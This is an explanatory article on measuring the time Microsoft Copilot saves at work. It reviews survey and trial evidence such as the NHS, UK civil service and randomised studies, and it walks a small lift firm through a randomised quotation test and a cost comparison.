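The market research firm Recon Analytics surveyed more than 150,000 people in the United States who pay for AI. Among workers who had only Copilot, 68% used it, compared with 18% of those who also had ChatGPT and 8% of those who had Gemini as well, according to the personal finance site Moneywise. The survey ended in January 2026, before Cowork existed, and companies that offer three assistants may employ different kinds of people from those that offer one. Moneywise overstates the result when it concludes that nine out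 of ten of Microsoft's 450 million users choose a competitor, because most of them were never offered all three. Still, the survey suggests that some workers use Copilot because their employer provides it rather than because they find it the most helpful.

The lift firm can look up how much its employees use Copilot. The usage reports now cover 28 days by default and show agents separately, according to Microsoft's *M365 Copilot usage reports* (2026). Data on individual users is also available through a programming interface. If 30 of the 50 employees haven't opened Copilot in 28 days, their seats are saving no time, and the firm needs a trial only to judge the other 20.

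### What the trials found

The best-known result comes from the National Health Service (NHS) in England. In July Nadella said the NHS was giving Copilot to 505,000 clinicians and other staff after a trial had shown an average saving of 43 minutes a day. The British government had announced that result in October 2025, from a trial with more than 30,000 workers at 90 NHS organisations. Neither Nadella nor the government gave a figure for similar staff who worked without Copilot, so there is nothing to compare the 43 minutes with.

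If all 505,000 people saved 43 minutes a day, the NHS would gain about 362,000 hours every working day, equivalent to about 48,000 full-time employees working 7.5-hour days. A gain that large should eventually show up in overtime, waiting times or the number of letters sent. Changes in those measures would be much better evidence than an average number of minutes saved.

British civil servants gave a lower estimate of 26 minutes saved a day on average. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (Government Digital Service, 2025) reports on their trial, in which about 20,000 staff had Copilot for three months at the end of 2024.

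Over the same months, the Department for Business and Trade ran a smaller pilot with 1,000 licences. Staff kept diaries of what they used Copilot for and how much time they thought it saved. The evaluators also gave some tasks to people with and without Copilot, and compared speed and quality. Copilot users summarised reports faster and better. They also wrote better emails, but hardly any faster. They made PowerPoint slides about seven minutes faster, but the slides were worse. In Excel they were slower and less accurate than colleagues without Copilot, although staff had reported saving time on data analysis in their diaries. The department found no solid evidence that the pilot had made it more productive.

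Few people did the timed tasks, so the seven minutes could easily have been four or ten. The contradiction over Excel is more instructive because it arose within one department, using one product, during the same three months.

Microsoft's own researchers took part in the largest randomised trial. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe, Immorlica and colleagues, 2025) studied 7,137 office workers at 66 companies for six months. The researchers chose at random who got Copilot, then measured everyone's activity in the Microsoft programs they already used. In the second half of the trial, the people who used Copilot spent two hours less on email each week and worked less outside normal hours. The researchers did not detect a change in the number or kind of tasks people did.

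| Trial | People | How it measured time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHS, announced 2025 | Over 30,000 | No comparison group reported | 43 minutes saved a day |
| Government Digital Service, 2024 | About 20,000 | Staff's own estimates | 26 minutes saved a day |
| Department for Business and Trade, 2024 | 1,000 licences | Diaries, plus timed tasks for a small group | Faster summaries and slides; slower work in Excel |
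| Dillon and colleagues, 2025 | 7,137 | Random access and recorded activity | Two hours less email a week for users |

Two hours a week is 24 minutes a working day, close to what the civil servants estimated, so people's estimates aren't always far off. But the two hours apply only to email and only to the 80% of people with access who used Copilot. The average saving across everyone with access is about 1.6 hours a week, which is the figure a buyer needs because Microsoft charges for unused seats too.

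### Why estimates tend to be too high

To estimate how much time Copilot saved, people have to imagine how long the task would have taken without it. Nobody timed that, and people naturally imagine the work as slow and tedious. They also remember the striking part, such as a page of text appearing in seconds, better than the 15 minutes they spent correcting it.

Some of the work Copilot does would not otherwise have been done. A manager who has it summarise a meeting she would never have written up may report saving 30 minutes, but her day is no shorter. Copilot can also save the writer time while taking up more of the reader's. An engineer who receives four pages where he used to get one spends longer reading, and nobody's estimate includes that time.

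The answers also tend to come from enthusiasts, who are more likely to volunteer for pilots and fill in surveys than people who gave up on Copilot in the first week. Staff who want to keep their licence have a reason to overstate how much time it saves.

In a 2025 experiment, the research group METR measured how wrong estimates of time saved can be. It took 246 real tasks from 16 experienced programmers and chose at random which ones they could use AI for. Afterwards the programmers thought AI had made them 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer with it. Coding tools have improved a lot since then, so the slowdown is no guide to how Code or GitHub Copilot affects speed today. The programmers' mistake is still relevant because they were experts judging work they did every day.

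Random assignment solves most of these problems. If a draw decides who gets Copilot, the two groups should have about the same proportion of enthusiasts, fast typists and people with a quiet month. If the groups are large enough, a later difference between them is probably due to Copilot. Researchers can also measure how long the work takes the group without Copilot, instead of asking users to guess.

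A survey is still worth running because it is the better way to find out what people use Copilot for, what annoys them and whether they would miss it. A trial that records only minutes would not show these things. Employees may also value Copilot for making their work less tedious, even if the work takes just as long.

### How far the old results apply

All of these trials took place before September 2026, so they tested the earlier products, mostly Chat and the assistants in Word, Excel, Outlook and Teams. Nobody can have completed a six-month trial of the merged app yet. Cowork is older, but the growth figure Nadella gave in October counts automated tasks, not the hours they save.

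The direction of the email and summary results probably still holds, since people use Chat and Outlook for the same things as before. The poor Excel results are the most likely to be out of date, because the models of 2024 were much weaker than those Copilot uses now. A firm that avoided Copilot in Excel because of the department's pilot has reason to try it now.

Other findings depend less on the model. Someone still has to check the result, and the benefit varies by task. In the randomised trial, people changed their own email habits, but their workload stayed the same. A better model doesn't by itself make a department reorganise its work.

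The old numbers are no guide to Cowork, Code or Autopilot. Handing over a whole proposal could save hours where a chat answer saves minutes, but a mistake could also take more work to fix. These parts also use credits, so a task that saves little time can cost more than it is worth.

### Setting up a test

The lift firm is too small to repeat Microsoft's trial, but it can test one kind of task well. Wayne Roye, who runs the New York reseller Troinet, told Millward that he looks for repetitive problems with results "that you can gauge and give metrics on". Repair quotations fit. For each one, an employee spends about an hour reading the engineer's report, looking up the customer's contract and the prices, and writing an offer. A colleague can tell whether the prices are right.

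The ten Cowork users could each write eight quotations in a month, four with Copilot and four without. In so small a firm, it makes sense to assign access by quotation rather than by person, because everyone then works both ways and differences in their speed don't skew the comparison.

1. Let people practise for two weeks. Otherwise the test measures how long it takes to learn Cowork.
2. Decide in advance what would count as success, for instance a saving of at least 12 minutes per quotation without an increase in serious errors. It's tempting to lower the bar after seeing the result.
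3. List each quotation before deciding how to write it. A random draw in a spreadsheet then assigns it to "with" or "without", so nobody can save the easy ones for Copilot.
4. Time all the work. That includes finding files, writing the request, answering Cowork's questions, checking and correcting. The clock can stop while Cowork is running, but only if the employee is doing something else.
5. Keep the failures. If Cowork produces something useless and the employee starts again by hand, the whole time counts as "with Copilot".
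6. Have a colleague look for errors without knowing how each quotation came about. A wrong price or a missing safety repair is serious, a clumsy sentence is not.
7. At the end, ask everyone how many minutes they think Copilot saved. The firm can use the difference between guess and clock to interpret later surveys.

The firm should also promise not to use the times to judge individual employees. People who fear for their bonuses will rush the checking, and the test won't show how long the work takes when it is checked properly.

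A larger organisation can assign seats to employees by lottery. If 400 employees want Copilot and there is money for 200 seats, a draw is also a fair way to distribute them, and the other 200 can have their turn later. The comparison between the two groups has to include everyone who won a seat, even those who never opened the app. If 60% of the winners use Copilot and each saves two hours a week, the average weekly saving is 1.2 hours per seat. Leaving out the other 40% would overstate that saving and make the groups no longer comparable, because the people who keep using Copilot are the ones it suits.

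Code needs a different approach, because the sales manager builds his dashboard only once. He can compare the time it took with the time it saves. If copying the figures used to take 45 minutes every Monday and checking the dashboard takes 5, he saves 40 minutes a week. He would recover six hours of building and two of testing after 12 weeks. He would need longer if a renamed column broke the dashboard in week ten and took an afternoon to fix.

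### Reading the result

Suppose the test of 80 quotations gives these averages:

| Minutes per quotation | Without Copilot | With Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the material or writing the request | 15 | 6 |
| Drafting and editing | 35 | 14 |
| Checking and correcting | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 60 | 40 |

Copilot saves 20 minutes. Without the row for checking it would appear to save 30, which is probably what the employees would guess.

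The 20-minute saving is the difference between two averages, each based on 40 quotations, and another month would give a slightly different number. If individual times typically differ from their group's average by about 20 minutes, the true saving is probably between 11 and 29 minutes. With only ten quotations in each group, it could be between almost nothing and nearly 40 minutes, a range too wide to make the test worthwhile.

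To compare the saving with the bill, assume that the ten people write 100 quotations a month between them, an hour of their time costs the firm $40, and each quotation is a medium Cowork task of 550 credits.

| Per month | Measured saving (20 minutes) | Apparent saving (30 minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the time | $1,333 | $2,000 |
| Credits | −$550 | −$550 |
| Ten seats | −$210 | −$210 |
| Left over | $573 | $1,240 |

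Leaving out the time spent checking more than doubles the apparent profit. The firm breaks even at 11.4 minutes saved per quotation, so even at the low end of the probable range it would lose very little.

Errors could still turn the profit into a loss. If the colleague found serious mistakes in 2 of the 40 quotations written without Copilot and 4 of the 40 written with it, the difference could easily be chance. But if it is real, using Copilot adds five bad quotations in every 100, and at $500 each they would cost the firm $2,500 a month. Having a second person spend five minutes checking the prices in each quotation would cost $333 and leave $240 of the profit. That check is sensible until the firm has enough quotations to know whether Copilot really makes more mistakes.

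The result applies only to quotations, so it can't justify the other 40 seats, which cost $840 a month. Each of those employees would have to save about half an hour a month to cover the price of a seat. That isn't much for someone who writes a lot of email, but a technician who spends the day in lift shafts is unlikely to save it.

An hour saved may also be worth more or less than $40 to the firm, which pays the same wages whether or not Copilot saves time. Each of the ten people gains about 3 hours and 20 minutes a month. If they use it to send quotations a day earlier and win more repairs, it may be worth more than $40 an hour. But the firm gets little for its $760 a month beyond slightly more relaxed staff if the time is scattered in five-minute gaps between other tasks. After three months, the manager can compare quotations sent, the days customers waited and overtime with the same months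 a year earlier.
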